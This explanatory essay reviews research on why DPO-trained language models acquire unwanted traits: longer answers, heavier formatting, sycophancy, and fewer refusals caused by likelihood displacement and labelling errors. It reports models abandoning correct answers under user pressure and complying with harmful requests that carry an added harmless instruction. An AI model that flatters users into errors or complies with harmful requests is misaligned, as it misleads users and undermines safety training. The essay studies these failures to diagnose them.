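Even when the models have enough parameters to represent the correct solution, RLHF and DPO may need different amounts of data. Shi and colleagues study answers of two tokens, each described by d features, where only k of the first token's features affect the reward. RLHF's reward model needs to learn only those k weights for the first token. When DPO's policy chooses the first token, it must also account for the reward the second is likely to bring, which depends on what the reference model tends to write next. The policy may therefore have to learn weights for nearly all d features.

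With n comparisons, the squared error in reward gaps shrinks at these rates:

DPO: d / n

separate reward model: k · log d / n

If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these formulas imply that DPO needs roughly 14 times as many comparisons to reach the same error, ignoring constants.

However, the faster rate requires a method that searches for the best set of k features, which quickly becomes impractical as d grows. The practical alternative guarantees only √(k · log d / n). The proof that DPO can't beat d / n requires at least about d² comparisons, and with that much data the practical method's guarantee is weaker than DPO's. Shi and colleagues therefore prove a clear advantage only for a reward model trained in a way developers wouldn't normally use. If each answer is a single choice instead of a sequence of tokens, their standard linear model shows no difference.

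In their experiment, they trained GPT-2 Large in the ordinary way on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, labelled for either overall quality or safety, and compared a separate reward model with DPO's implicit reward. The separate model outperformed the implicit reward as data became scarcer, for both kinds of label. This supports the practical claim that DPO needs more data, but not necessarily the explanation based on a few important features. Razin and colleagues propose that the implicit reward relies too heavily on wording, which could also make it need more examples.

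### Is this misgeneralization?

In the length example, the shift towards long answers fits the definition of reward misgeneralization, because the implicit reward is higher for the long answer than for the short one, which the raters liked best. The shift isn't a faithful preference, since it goes against what the raters liked, even though every label is faithful. It isn't policy exploitation either, since all three answers appear in the data and training never searches for new ones.

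It is arguably a further source because the usual remedies don't work. More labels for the same mix of pairs only bring DPO closer to the wrong answer, and more careful raters would give the same labels. Held-out pairs from that mix don't reveal the problem either, because nearly all of them compare long with medium, and the implicit reward predicts the raters' choices on those perfectly. A developer has to change which pairs raters see or use a more expressive policy.

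It still makes sense to call this misgeneralization, because researchers can detect it in the same way, by finding pairs on which the learned reward and the raters disagree. But they need to look beyond the usual mix of pairs, and the remedy depends on whether the cause is too little data or too little capacity. Whoever selects the pairs can also influence the trait without changing anyone's preferences. If a developer draws pairs from a model that rarely writes short answers, raters who prefer short answers will seldom be able to choose one.

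A limited policy can create a trait under RLHF too. When raters consider the long and short answers equally good and an accurate reward model scores them equally, RLHF with a low beta can still end up giving one of them almost every time. Because the reward model is separate, a researcher can check its scores against the raters' preferences to tell whether the trait came from the reward model or the policy. In DPO, the implicit reward is computed from the policy, so a limit on the policy also limits the reward.

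## Where does the extra length of DPO-trained models come from?

Much of the extra length seems to come from the preference labels. They favour longer answers only slightly, but DPO can turn a slight preference into a large change. In the experiment that comes closest to measuring their contribution, the labels accounted for about half of the increase in length. Nobody has yet measured how much of the rest comes from an implicit reward that generalizes badly and how much from a loss that may be sensitive to length.

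### Answers twice as long

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Ermon and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on two human-labelled datasets, Anthropic's HH dialogues and the TL;DR Reddit summaries. In both, the chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. The table gives lengths in tokens.

| Dataset | Chosen, mean | Rejected, mean | Chosen, median | Rejected, median | Standard deviation (chosen) |
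|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 79.6 | 75.7 | 57 | 51 | 74.0 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 37.9 | 35.2 | 36 | 34 | 13.9 |

After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average, and many were far longer than the answers in the data. A lower beta produced longer answers.

On HH with a beta of 0.1, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at about the same point, but length and KL divergence kept rising. Park and colleagues suspect that the model first learned to write longer answers, which GPT-4 is known to rate higher, and then failed to learn subtler qualities.

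Their remedy subtracts a penalty of α per token from the reward in the RLHF objective. The derivation of DPO then goes through as before and gives the loss

−log σ( m + α · (length of chosen − length of rejected) )

where m is the usual margin between the two implicit rewards. Suppose α is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer. The extra term adds 0.5, so the loss treats part of the label as already explained by length. At the start of training, this lowers the pair's weight in the gradient from 0.50 to 0.38. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62.

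This method, which later papers call R-DPO, kept answers much closer to the reference model's length. At the same beta, it raised the win rate slightly on HH and lowered it slightly on TL;DR, but neither difference was statistically significant. R-DPO models with a low beta wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO models with a beta of 0.5, but their win rates were higher by close to 20% on HH and 15% on TL;DR. The R-DPO models had also diverged further from the reference model, so length is not just a proxy for KL divergence.

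### How a small preference becomes a large one

The RLHF objective can greatly enlarge a mild preference even when every step works perfectly. A doubling in length could therefore reflect the preference data faithfully, even though it looks far too large when the chosen answers were only 5 to 8% longer.

The following calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from any of the papers. Suppose an answer that is 50 tokens longer wins 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20, which is about 0.004 per token. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward / β). If the reference model's answer lengths follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, this moves the average length by

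(reward per token) · s² / β

With s = 74 and the same rater preference, the average length rises by about 220 tokens at a beta of 0.1 and by about 44 at a beta of 0.5. The spread of lengths matters as much as the preference, because DPO can only make long answers more likely if the reference model already produces them sometimes.

The HH raters' preference was weaker than that. If both answers come from the reference model and the preference is mild, the chosen answer should be longer than the rejected one by about (reward per token) · s². The expected growth in length is therefore the average length gap divided by beta.

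| Dataset | Gap in the data | Growth at β = 0.5 | Growth at β = 0.1 | Growth at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 3.9 tokens | 8 | 39 | 78 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 2.7 tokens | 5 | 27 | 54 |

At a beta of 0.1, this would explain about half of a doubling on HH and about 70% of one on TL;DR.

These figures depend heavily on the shape of the length distribution. HH lengths are skewed, with a mean close to the standard deviation and a much lower median. They look more like the lengths of responses from a model that is equally likely to stop after every token. For that distribution, the 3.9-token gap implies that the average length would grow by about 76 tokens at a beta of 0.1, nearly doubling. At a beta of 0.05, the average would be thousands of tokens.

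The calculation assumes that each additional token is worth the same however long the answer already is, but the raters mostly compared answers of around 80 tokens. They may well have preferred 100 tokens to 80 and still have disliked 400. An implicit reward that keeps rising at the same rate past the lengths raters prefer has misgeneralized, even if its slope on the data is exactly right. Some of the growth in length therefore comes from a preference that training passed on and some from extrapolating that preference, and we can't tell from average lengths how much comes from each.

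The length penalty provides a rough check on whether the labels explain all of the extra length. On HH, Park and colleagues used an α of 0.01, more than twice the slope in the 55% example and many times the slope that the HH gap implies. With that penalty, an exactly optimal policy should write shorter answers than the reference model, unless the two answers to a prompt usually have very similar lengths. The penalized models still wrote slightly longer answers, which suggests that something besides the raters' average preference increased length.

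### Is the implicit reward biased towards length?

Park and colleagues attribute the extra length to DPO exploiting errors in its own implicit reward. They scored two sets of answers with the implicit reward and measured how well length predicted the scores. Length had little or no correlation with the scores on the preference data, but it explained 30 to 46% of their variation on answers the policy had written. They concluded that the implicit reward has little bias towards length on familiar answers but a strong one out of distribution.

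If that's right, most of the extra length comes from reward misgeneralization. But part of the correlation is an artefact of scoring a policy's own answers with its own implicit reward.

The implicit reward on a policy's own answers averages beta times the KL divergence from the reference model, regardless of the answers' quality. Each token's log-ratio in these answers, log(π_θ / π_ref), is also zero or positive on average, so the implicit reward tends to grow with length even if training taught the model nothing about length.

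The effect can be large. When two models differ only slightly, the variance of each token's log-ratio is about twice its mean. If that mean is 0.03 and answers average 160 tokens with a standard deviation of 74, length explains about 34% of the variation in the implicit reward, which is within the range that Park and colleagues found. These inputs are assumptions, so the match may be partly luck, but the calculation shows that a correlation of this size can arise without a learned bias.

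The low correlation on the preference data is also hard to interpret, because the artefact works in the opposite direction on this data. The chosen answers usually resemble those the reference model writes, so their expected log-ratio per token is zero or negative, and the implicit reward should fall with length. There could therefore be a real preference for longer answers even though the correlation is near zero.

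Another reason for doubt is that the implicit rewards of the length-penalized models also correlated strongly with length on their own answers, although those answers had grown much less. The correlation should have been weaker in these models if it reflected a bias that was driving the growth, but not if it came from the artefact.

Rafailov and colleagues ran a similar regression for Pythia models of three sizes at many points in training. Length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models, especially the one with 1 billion parameters, and when the policy had stayed close to the reference model. They suggest that a model relies on simple features such as length when it has little capacity or is kept close to the reference model.

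The artefact could explain some of the difference between model sizes, because the smallest model drifted furthest and its log-ratios would have been larger. It can't easily explain the result for policies that stayed close to the reference model. In the simple calculation above, length explains less of the variation when log-ratios are smaller, because random differences between tokens matter more. The finding that a tighter KL budget increases reliance on length is therefore the best evidence in these regressions for a learned bias. It also fits Park and colleagues' observation that most of the lengthening happens early.

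A fairer test would score answers that neither the policy nor the reference model wrote and that differ in length but not in content. Regressions on a policy's own samples can't show how much of the growth in length comes from misgeneralization, and the 30 to 46% figure is a share of the variation in reward, not of the extra tokens.

### Does the loss favour long answers?

Some researchers attribute the extra length to the DPO loss itself. If they are right, answers could get longer even when raters don't care about length, and collecting better labels wouldn't solve the problem.

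DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a longer answer contributes more terms. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO therefore overestimates the reward when the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one, underestimates it when the chosen answer is shorter, and learns too much from pairs where the chosen answer is longer.

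The direction of this effect depends on the log-ratios. Suppose beta is 0.1, one answer has 200 tokens and the other has 100. If the chosen answer's log-ratio averages +0.05 per token and the rejected answer's averages +0.02, the margin is 0.8 when the chosen answer is the long one and 0.1 when it is the short one. This is the overestimate Lu and colleagues describe. But DPO gives less weight to pairs with a large margin, so it would learn less from each token of the pair with the long chosen answer.

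Both log-ratios often fall during DPO. If they average −0.02 per token for the chosen answer and −0.05 for the rejected one, the margin is only 0.1 when the chosen answer is long and 0.8 when it is short. The pair with the long chosen answer gets about one and a half times the weight of the other pair. This could make DPO favour length, though through a different mechanism from the one in the paper.

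Lu and colleagues' remedy, SamPO, randomly picks as many tokens from the longer answer as the shorter one contains, then computes the margin from those tokens and the shorter answer. To test whether the loss depends on length, they took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model on each set and averaged its scores on five benchmarks.

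| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen answer always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| Full dataset | 52.0 | 52.8 |

Both methods use the same labels in each row, so the loss must cause DPO's accuracy to collapse on the second set. This shows that the loss is sensitive to length. But the scores measure accuracy, not answer length, so they don't show that the loss would lengthen answers if long and short ones won equally often.

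Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a mathematical argument. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probability of each answer and find that the ratio of the two derivatives is

π_θ(rejected) / π_θ(chosen)

Every extra token lowers an answer's probability, so the ratio of the rejected answer's probability to the chosen answer's can be enormous when the chosen answer is longer. Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO then mainly makes the long chosen answer more likely. When the rejected answer is longer, DPO mainly makes it less likely, which doesn't necessarily make the short chosen answer more likely.

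The ratio is correct, but it matters little for training. An update changes the network's parameters, and an answer's probability changes in proportion to the probability itself. If the chosen answer is a million times less likely than the rejected one, the derivative with respect to its probability is a million times larger, but its probability also moves a million times less for the same change in log-probability, so the two factors cancel. The derivatives with respect to the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities therefore have the same size, whatever the answers' lengths.

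Their method, LD-DPO, may still work for other reasons. It counts tokens in full up to the length of the shorter answer and multiplies the log-probabilities of the remaining tokens by a number α between 0 and 1. (This α is unrelated to the penalty in R-DPO.) An α of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and an α of 0 ignores the extra tokens.

One of their results suggests that pairs with a long rejected answer matter too. Llama 3 8B Instruct trained with DPO produced answers of 393 tokens on AlpacaEval 2. Discounting the extra tokens only in chosen answers reduced this to 352, and discounting them only in rejected answers reduced it to 351. The second reduction is surprising because discounting those tokens weakens the push against long rejected answers. A plausible reason is that DPO can no longer lower the loss just by making the end of a long rejected answer less likely, so the model learns more from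 the short chosen one.

A third approach normalizes the reward by length. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant, as the implicit reward. The paper points out that a summed log-probability is lower for longer answers, so a model that uses it as a reward must inflate the probability of long chosen answers to rank them first. Without the normalization, the model trained with SimPO wrote longer and worse answers.

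That experiment doesn't show that DPO has the same problem. In DPO, every answer starts with an implicit reward of zero, so a long chosen answer has no initial disadvantage for training to overcome.

Liu and colleagues compared all these methods on UltraFeedback. The table gives the average number of tokens per answer on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Before | DPO | SamPO | SimPO | R-DPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
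| Llama 2 13B, base | 220 | 266 | 259 | 246 | 198 | 208 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 452 | 487 | 484 | 471 | 461 | 449 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 167 | 235 | 200 | 194 | 155 | 144 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 326 | 393 | 368 | 374 | 318 | 308 |
| Qwen2 7B, base | 173 | 204 | 187 | 181 | 168 | 155 |
| Qwen2 7B, instruct | 373 | 437 | 399 | 430 | 365 | 356 |

DPO lengthened answers in every setting, by 8 to 41%. In every setting, LD-DPO made answers shorter than they were before preference training and had the highest length-controlled win rate. The best α was lower for Llama 2 13B than for the newer models, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that more capable models are less sensitive to length. However, they chose the best α by performance, so it also reflects the judge's preferences.

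A method can shorten answers without removing the cause of their length. R-DPO would shorten them even if raters had wanted every extra token. LD-DPO discounts the extra text in the longer answer, so it also discounts whatever raters valued there. It makes answers shorter than they were before training, which suggests that it does more than correct a calculation error unrelated to raters' preferences.

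Changing the loss doesn't reliably stop answers from getting longer either. SimPO is normalized by length, yet Meng and colleagues' strongest SimPO model wrote answers 17% longer than the Gemma 2 9B chat model it started from. In Lu and colleagues' experiments on HH, SimPO's answers averaged only 15 tokens, with replies such as "Sure!". SamPO cut the average on HH from 250 tokens to 113 but raised it on TL;DR from 54 to 70.

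Even ordinary DPO doesn't always make answers longer. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback, its answers grew by a fifth. Lu and colleagues also trained that model on UltraFeedback, with different training and generation settings, and its answers stayed at about 420 tokens. If the loss alone made answers longer, growth should be harder to avoid.

### Changing the labels

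Studies that change how they treat the labels and keep the rest of the training similar give more direct evidence about the labels. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, a 2025 paper on learning from weak models' answers, the researchers labelled answers either with GPT-4o or with a simple rule based on the size of the model that wrote them. DPO on the GPT-4o labels produced answers about 200 characters longer than DPO on the rule's labels. The researchers attribute the difference to language-model judges' known preference for longer answers. If so, the labels would accurately reflect what the judge prefers, whether or not people share that preference.

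*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) uses human labels from MultiPref, a dataset that records which of 227 annotators made each judgement. An answer with at least 1.5 times as many words as the other had about a 73% chance of being preferred. Ordinary DPO lengthened the answers of Qwen2.5 0.5B from 289 tokens to 384, and those of Llama 3.1 8B from 310 to 378.

BA-DPO adds a number to the margin when one answer in a pair is long and the other isn't. It learns this number along with the policy and drops it after training. The number can therefore account for the raters' general preference for long answers, so that the preference doesn't have to be built into the policy. Unlike R-DPO, BA-DPO has no fixed length penalty.

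BA-DPO removed 45 to 51% of the growth in length in both models. DPO's implicit reward predicted the raters' choices better when the answers differed greatly in length than when they didn't. The difference was 13 percentage points for the small model and 9 for the large one. BA-DPO reduced it to between 0 and 5 points, but the estimates are imprecise because each method had only three training runs.

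About half of the growth in length on MultiPref therefore seems to depend on labels that favour long answers. This is the best available estimate of the share due to faithful preference. It may be too low because BA-DPO ignores pairs in which one answer is only slightly longer. But it may also be too high, because the number BA-DPO adds reduces the weight of pairs with long chosen answers, which would also correct any bias in the loss.

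Ferrara and colleagues also prove that nobody can tell from the labels whether length deserves the reward. If every annotator is equally biased towards long answers, the votes look exactly as they would if longer answers were better. The raters preferred length in both cases, so the attribution is the same, but the difference matters to a developer deciding whether to remove the trait.

Estimates of the loss's effect on length differ even in direction. In Liu and colleagues' six settings, SamPO removed between 9 and 59% of the growth in answer length under DPO. On MultiPref, it increased that growth by 38% in the small model and 7% in the large one. No consistent share of the growth can be assigned to the summing of token terms in the loss, although the summing may well interact with the labels.

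Misgeneralization clearly contributes in some cases, but nobody has measured how much. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which trains models on synthetic pairs to update their knowledge, reports answers that ran on until they hit the length limit. The model typically gave its answer in the first 6% of the text and then repeated an explanatory sentence, in one case 23 times. The researchers identify this as the extrapolation that Park and colleagues described. It's hard to imagine that raters wanted such repetition, so at least in this case the extra tokens don't faithfully reflect a preference.

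All of the extra length can be explained without policy exploitation in the RLHF sense. What Park and colleagues call exploitation is better described as a preference for length that the model extends beyond the answers people compared.

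## Do formatting, sycophancy and refusals follow the same pattern?

Formatting, sycophancy and refusals seem to have different main sources. Formatting mostly reflects the labels, although those labels often come from a biased model. Sycophancy can grow under DPO even when the chosen answers are no more agreeable than the rejected ones, but the increase is large only with some datasets and some tests. Refusals can become rarer even when the labels favour refusing, because DPO can lower the probability of both answers in a pair.

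### Formatting

People seem to like some formatting. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched pairs, both people and reward models tended to choose the answer with a list. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that bold text, lists and exclamation marks were more common in winning answers than in losing answers across about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 usually favoured these features more strongly than people did, and it also favoured emojis and links. These counts don't control for quality, so an answer with a list may have won because it was more complete.

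Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to create a format preference. They removed answers with bold text or lists from a set of UltraFeedback pairs, then added a few pairs in which the chosen answer had the format and the rejected one was the same answer without it. They trained an explicit reward model, based on Llama 3 8B, on each mixture. For each format, they tested the model on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in that format. An unbiased model would choose the formatted version about half the time.

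| Biased pairs added | Chooses bold text | Chooses lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

An addition of 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. So few may be enough because the two answers in each pair differ only in format, and no other pair in the data favors an unformatted answer over a formatted one. It might take more in ordinary data, where some formatted answers are rejected.

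The researchers then used the reward models to label data for DPO. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and the researchers ran DPO on those pairs with a beta of 0.1. The starting model already used a lot of bold text and lists, and every trained model used more. Training on labels from a reward model with a stronger bias towards bold text produced a model that used more of it.

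The error therefore came from the explicit reward model that chose the labels, and DPO passed it on. The experiment didn't train DPO directly on the injected pairs, so the finding that less than 1% of the data can create a strong bias applies only to explicit reward models. It is plausible that an implicit reward would learn the same bias, but the experiment doesn't test this.

A simple account of inherited bias doesn't explain why DPO produced more lists when trained on labels from the reward model without injected pairs, since that model was almost indifferent to lists. The answers it ranked best for other reasons, such as completeness, may have contained more lists, and DPO could then have learned to write lists along with the better content. Format can therefore predict the label in a dataset even when the labeller is neutral on matched pairs.

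Zhang and colleagues also directly tested the implicit reward of Zephyr 7B, a DPO model trained on GPT-4's labels for UltraFeedback. The reward was higher for the version with exclamation marks 72% of the time, but higher for the version with bold text only 37.5% of the time. They describe these biases as consistent with the training data, but exclamation marks were slightly less common in chosen answers (22.5%) than in rejected ones (24.0%). The higher reward for exclamation marks could be reward misgeneralization. However, they computed the reward relative to the model's base version, so it may include changes from fine-tuning before DPO.

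Formatting bias grew worse when the policy wrote new answers during training. Starting from a model that used less formatting, the researchers compared one round of DPO on 60,000 prompts with three rounds on 20,000 each. In each of the three rounds, the current policy wrote new answers and the reward model labeled them. The three rounds produced much more formatting than the single large round, and the first of the three alone produced as much. PPO also produced more formatting than single-round DPO. Repeated exposure to a biased reward model therefore mattered more than the number of pairs.

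### What raters reward when they reward agreement

Raters' preference for agreement is weaker and less consistent. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) used a language model to grade how far each answer in three human-labelled datasets agreed with the user. The share of comparisons in which the chosen answer was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three.

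Some of this agreement was deserved because the user had made a valid factual claim, and in those cases the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters may therefore have rewarded real sycophancy on such claims, although these comparisons don't hold the rest of the answer constant either.

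Bhattacharjee and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a language-model judge in their training experiment. They didn't train a model with DPO on these datasets, so we can't tell from their results whether DPO would amplify the small preference in the human labels.

### Sycophancy from pairs that don't favour it

The most direct DPO evidence comes from OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released its training data and intermediate checkpoints. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answered correctly. They then objected in one of 11 ways, such as claiming to have checked a textbook. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after.

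Nearly half of the DPO pairs had no rater. For these pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer, and Qwen3 0.6B, a much smaller model, wrote every rejected one. Training on these pairs alone raised the rate to 35%, and swapping their labels lowered it to 0.6%. Training only on the pairs labelled by a GPT judge, whose answers came from many models, raised the rate less than half as much as training on the full dataset.

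The larger model's answers weren't visibly more sycophantic. According to a language-model judge, 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones in the full dataset agreed with the user's stance. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was chosen 10.6% of the time. Users corrected a fact in only 11 of about 260,000 pairs, and both answers complied each time.

Blank and colleagues explain the increase through the identity of the two writers. If model C writes every chosen answer and model R every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is

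log(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the two models give to answer y. Learning this reward makes the policy more like C and less like R, perhaps even in situations that never appear in the data. Qwen3 32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Across 15 DPO runs with different pairs of writers, the logarithm of this ratio explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy.

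That correlation doesn't prove that sycophancy itself passed from writer to student. Larger models gave in more often, but they also tend to follow instructions better. An objection such as "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately" is partly an instruction, so a policy that had learned to follow instructions more readily would also give in more often.

Under either explanation, the evidence supports reward misgeneralization more than faithful preference, because the labelling rule was meant to reward quality and the visible content of the pairs mostly favoured correcting the user. The effect isn't specific to DPO's loss, since IPO, SimPO and four other preference objectives increased sycophancy at least as much. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, so the contrast with the rejected answers contributes to the increase.

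*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) offers some support from a smaller OLMo model. It compares pairs written by two models with pairs from a larger pool, and attributes a substantial difference in reward accuracy and margin to spurious features of those two models. However, it concerns general performance, not sycophancy.

### Why another study finds little increase

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion, based on three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a maths or medical question, the Perez tests measure agreement with the user's opinions, and ELEPHANT measures flattering or evasive advice. The table shows scores before and after the preference-training stage, which was DPO for OLMo and Tulu and a related method called APO for SmolLM3.

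| Model | SycEval | Perez | ELEPHANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5% → 63.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 83.9% → 87.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 50.9% → 45.1% | 84.8% → 92.0% | 74.5% → 73.7% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4% → 48.0% | 91.8% → 91.8% | 76.6% → 74.2% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Much of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training may still be partly responsible for that, because much of the fine-tuning data came from other models that had undergone preference training.

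The two studies measured the same stage of OLMo 3 and found increases of 20 points and 3 points in how often it gave in to objections. Different starting rates don't explain the gap, since the odds of giving in grew about 3.5-fold in one test and only 1.15-fold in the other. The tests also differed in their questions, objections and required answer length, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time. I would therefore treat the large increase as a real effect on one kind of exchange, not as an estimate of how much DPO increases sycophancy in general.

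The two studies agree better on Tulu. Both found that its official DPO stage slightly reduced how often it gave in. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in its DPO data with ones from the two Qwen models, Tulu gave in more than twice as often as before DPO. The choice of pairs therefore explains these results better than the use of DPO itself.

The studies also differ on what the pairs contain. Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activations that separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic choices, then scored the training data along it. Chosen answers scored higher than rejected ones in all three model families. In the other study, the judge found agreement about equally common in chosen and rejected answers. The highest-scoring datasets in Yang and colleagues' study often contained words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly measure a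 warm tone. Chosen answers could have more of that tone without openly agreeing more often.

### Likelihood displacement

A model trained with DPO can acquire behaviour that is directly contrary to its preference labels. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied cases in which the DPO loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers both fall. They call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good answers, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

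They first showed this by training on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and much of that probability went to "Yes". When they trained for "Yes" over "No" instead, the probability of "Yes" also fell, but it went mainly to variants such as "yes".

A simple calculation, which isn't from the paper, shows how this can happen. Place the words on a line by meaning, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. The model stores a number h for the prompt, and each word's raw score changes by its position times the change in h. Training "No" over "Never" increases h, because the difference between their positions is −1 − (−2) = +1. If h rises by 2, the probabilities change as follows:

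| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 80% | 23% |
| Never (rejected) | 15% | 0.6% |
| Yes (in neither answer) | 5% | 77% |

"No" is now 39 times as likely as "Never", up from about five times, so the DPO loss has improved. But the direction that separates the two negative words also points towards "Yes". Razin and colleagues prove a corresponding result for real models, which represent words with long vectors. Among words outside the pair, those whose vectors align best with the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's gain the most.

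For longer answers, they measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

S(chosen) · S(rejected) − S(chosen) · S(chosen)

Here S is the sum of the network's internal vectors as it processes an answer, and the dot is an inner product. A high score means that the model represents the rejected answer much like the chosen one. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs that differed in score. The probability of the chosen answers fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict these changes.

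### Training to refuse and getting fewer refusals

Razin and colleagues then trained two chat models solely to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal, and if both answers were the same kind, a separate reward model chose between them. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma 2B fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

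Both models already refused most of the requests, so for more than 70% of prompts both answers were refusals. DPO therefore trained the models to prefer one refusal over a similar one, much as in the "No" and "Never" example, and probability moved to answers that complied. Choosing the preferred answer at random gave similar results, so the reward model's choices between similar answers didn't cause the shift.

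This rules out faithful preference, at least with respect to the judge's labels. Exploitation in the RLHF sense doesn't fit either, because DPO trained on a fixed set of answers and never scored new ones. The closest match is the drift towards unrated answers described earlier, which is clearly harmful here because the labels were meant to discourage compliance. One could also call it reward misgeneralization, since the implicit reward ends up favouring compliance on the affected prompts, but in DPO this follows automatically from the change in probabilities.

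Comparing different answers fixed the problem without changing what counted as a good answer, which supports the diagnosis. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO increased refusals. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but when they kept more, the refusal rate fell again. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the fall, though it raised refusals less. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled answers from a wider range of models showed no displacement.

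Displacement between two refusals may not fully explain why refusals fell. Refusals also fell when the researchers trained only on pairs in which both answers complied. Displacement towards the opposite meaning would alone have made refusals more common on those prompts, so some other effect, perhaps learning from the compliant text itself, must have outweighed it.

The experiment also covered only two fairly small models and used only unsafe prompts, without the varied data of a normal DPO run. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following, where DPO tends to improve performance.

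### Do the chosen and rejected gradients interfere?

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) trace displacement to an imbalance between the two halves of the DPO loss. Like Liu and colleagues in their argument about length, they start from the gradients with respect to the two answers' probabilities. As the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, its gradient grows without limit relative to the chosen answer's. They conclude that DPO then stops improving the chosen answer and only suppresses the rejected one. Because the two answers often share words and patterns, this lowers the chosen answer's probability too, and the lost probability spreads to answers outside the data.

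The first step has the same flaw as the length argument, because the imbalance disappears when log-probabilities are used instead of probabilities. A simpler asymmetry remains, because a chosen answer with a probability of 80% can gain at most 20 percentage points, while the rejected answer can keep becoming less likely without limit. The point about shared words also still holds, and it agrees with Razin and colleagues' finding that similar answers cause more displacement.

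Yan and colleagues tested their account on a small network with four prompts and ten possible answers. The chosen answers became more likely at first, then less likely over hundreds of passes through the data, while answers outside the pairs gained probability. This displacement was mildest when the chosen and rejected answers both started out fairly likely, as they would if the policy had written them. But in the refusal experiment the models wrote both answers, and displacement was severe. Using the policy's own answers therefore doesn't prevent displacement if those answers are too similar.

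In Gopalan and colleagues' three-answer example, the best answer loses probability even at the exact minimum of the loss, so slow or unbalanced training isn't the only possible cause of such a drop.

### Tracing a behaviour to particular pairs

The labels can also directly cause a fall in refusals. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) found that OLMo 2 7B had learned during DPO to comply with some harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. Before DPO, the model almost always refused these requests, with or without the added instruction.

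To find the pairs responsible, they ran the old and new answers to the same request through the pre-DPO model and took the difference between its average internal activations on each. They did the same for the chosen and rejected answers in each of the 378,341 training pairs, then ranked the pairs by how closely their difference matched the one between the old and new answers. Some of the matching pairs had a compliant answer marked as chosen and a refusal marked as rejected. These were labelling errors by GPT-4o, which had scored the answers, and DPO passed them on to the trained model.

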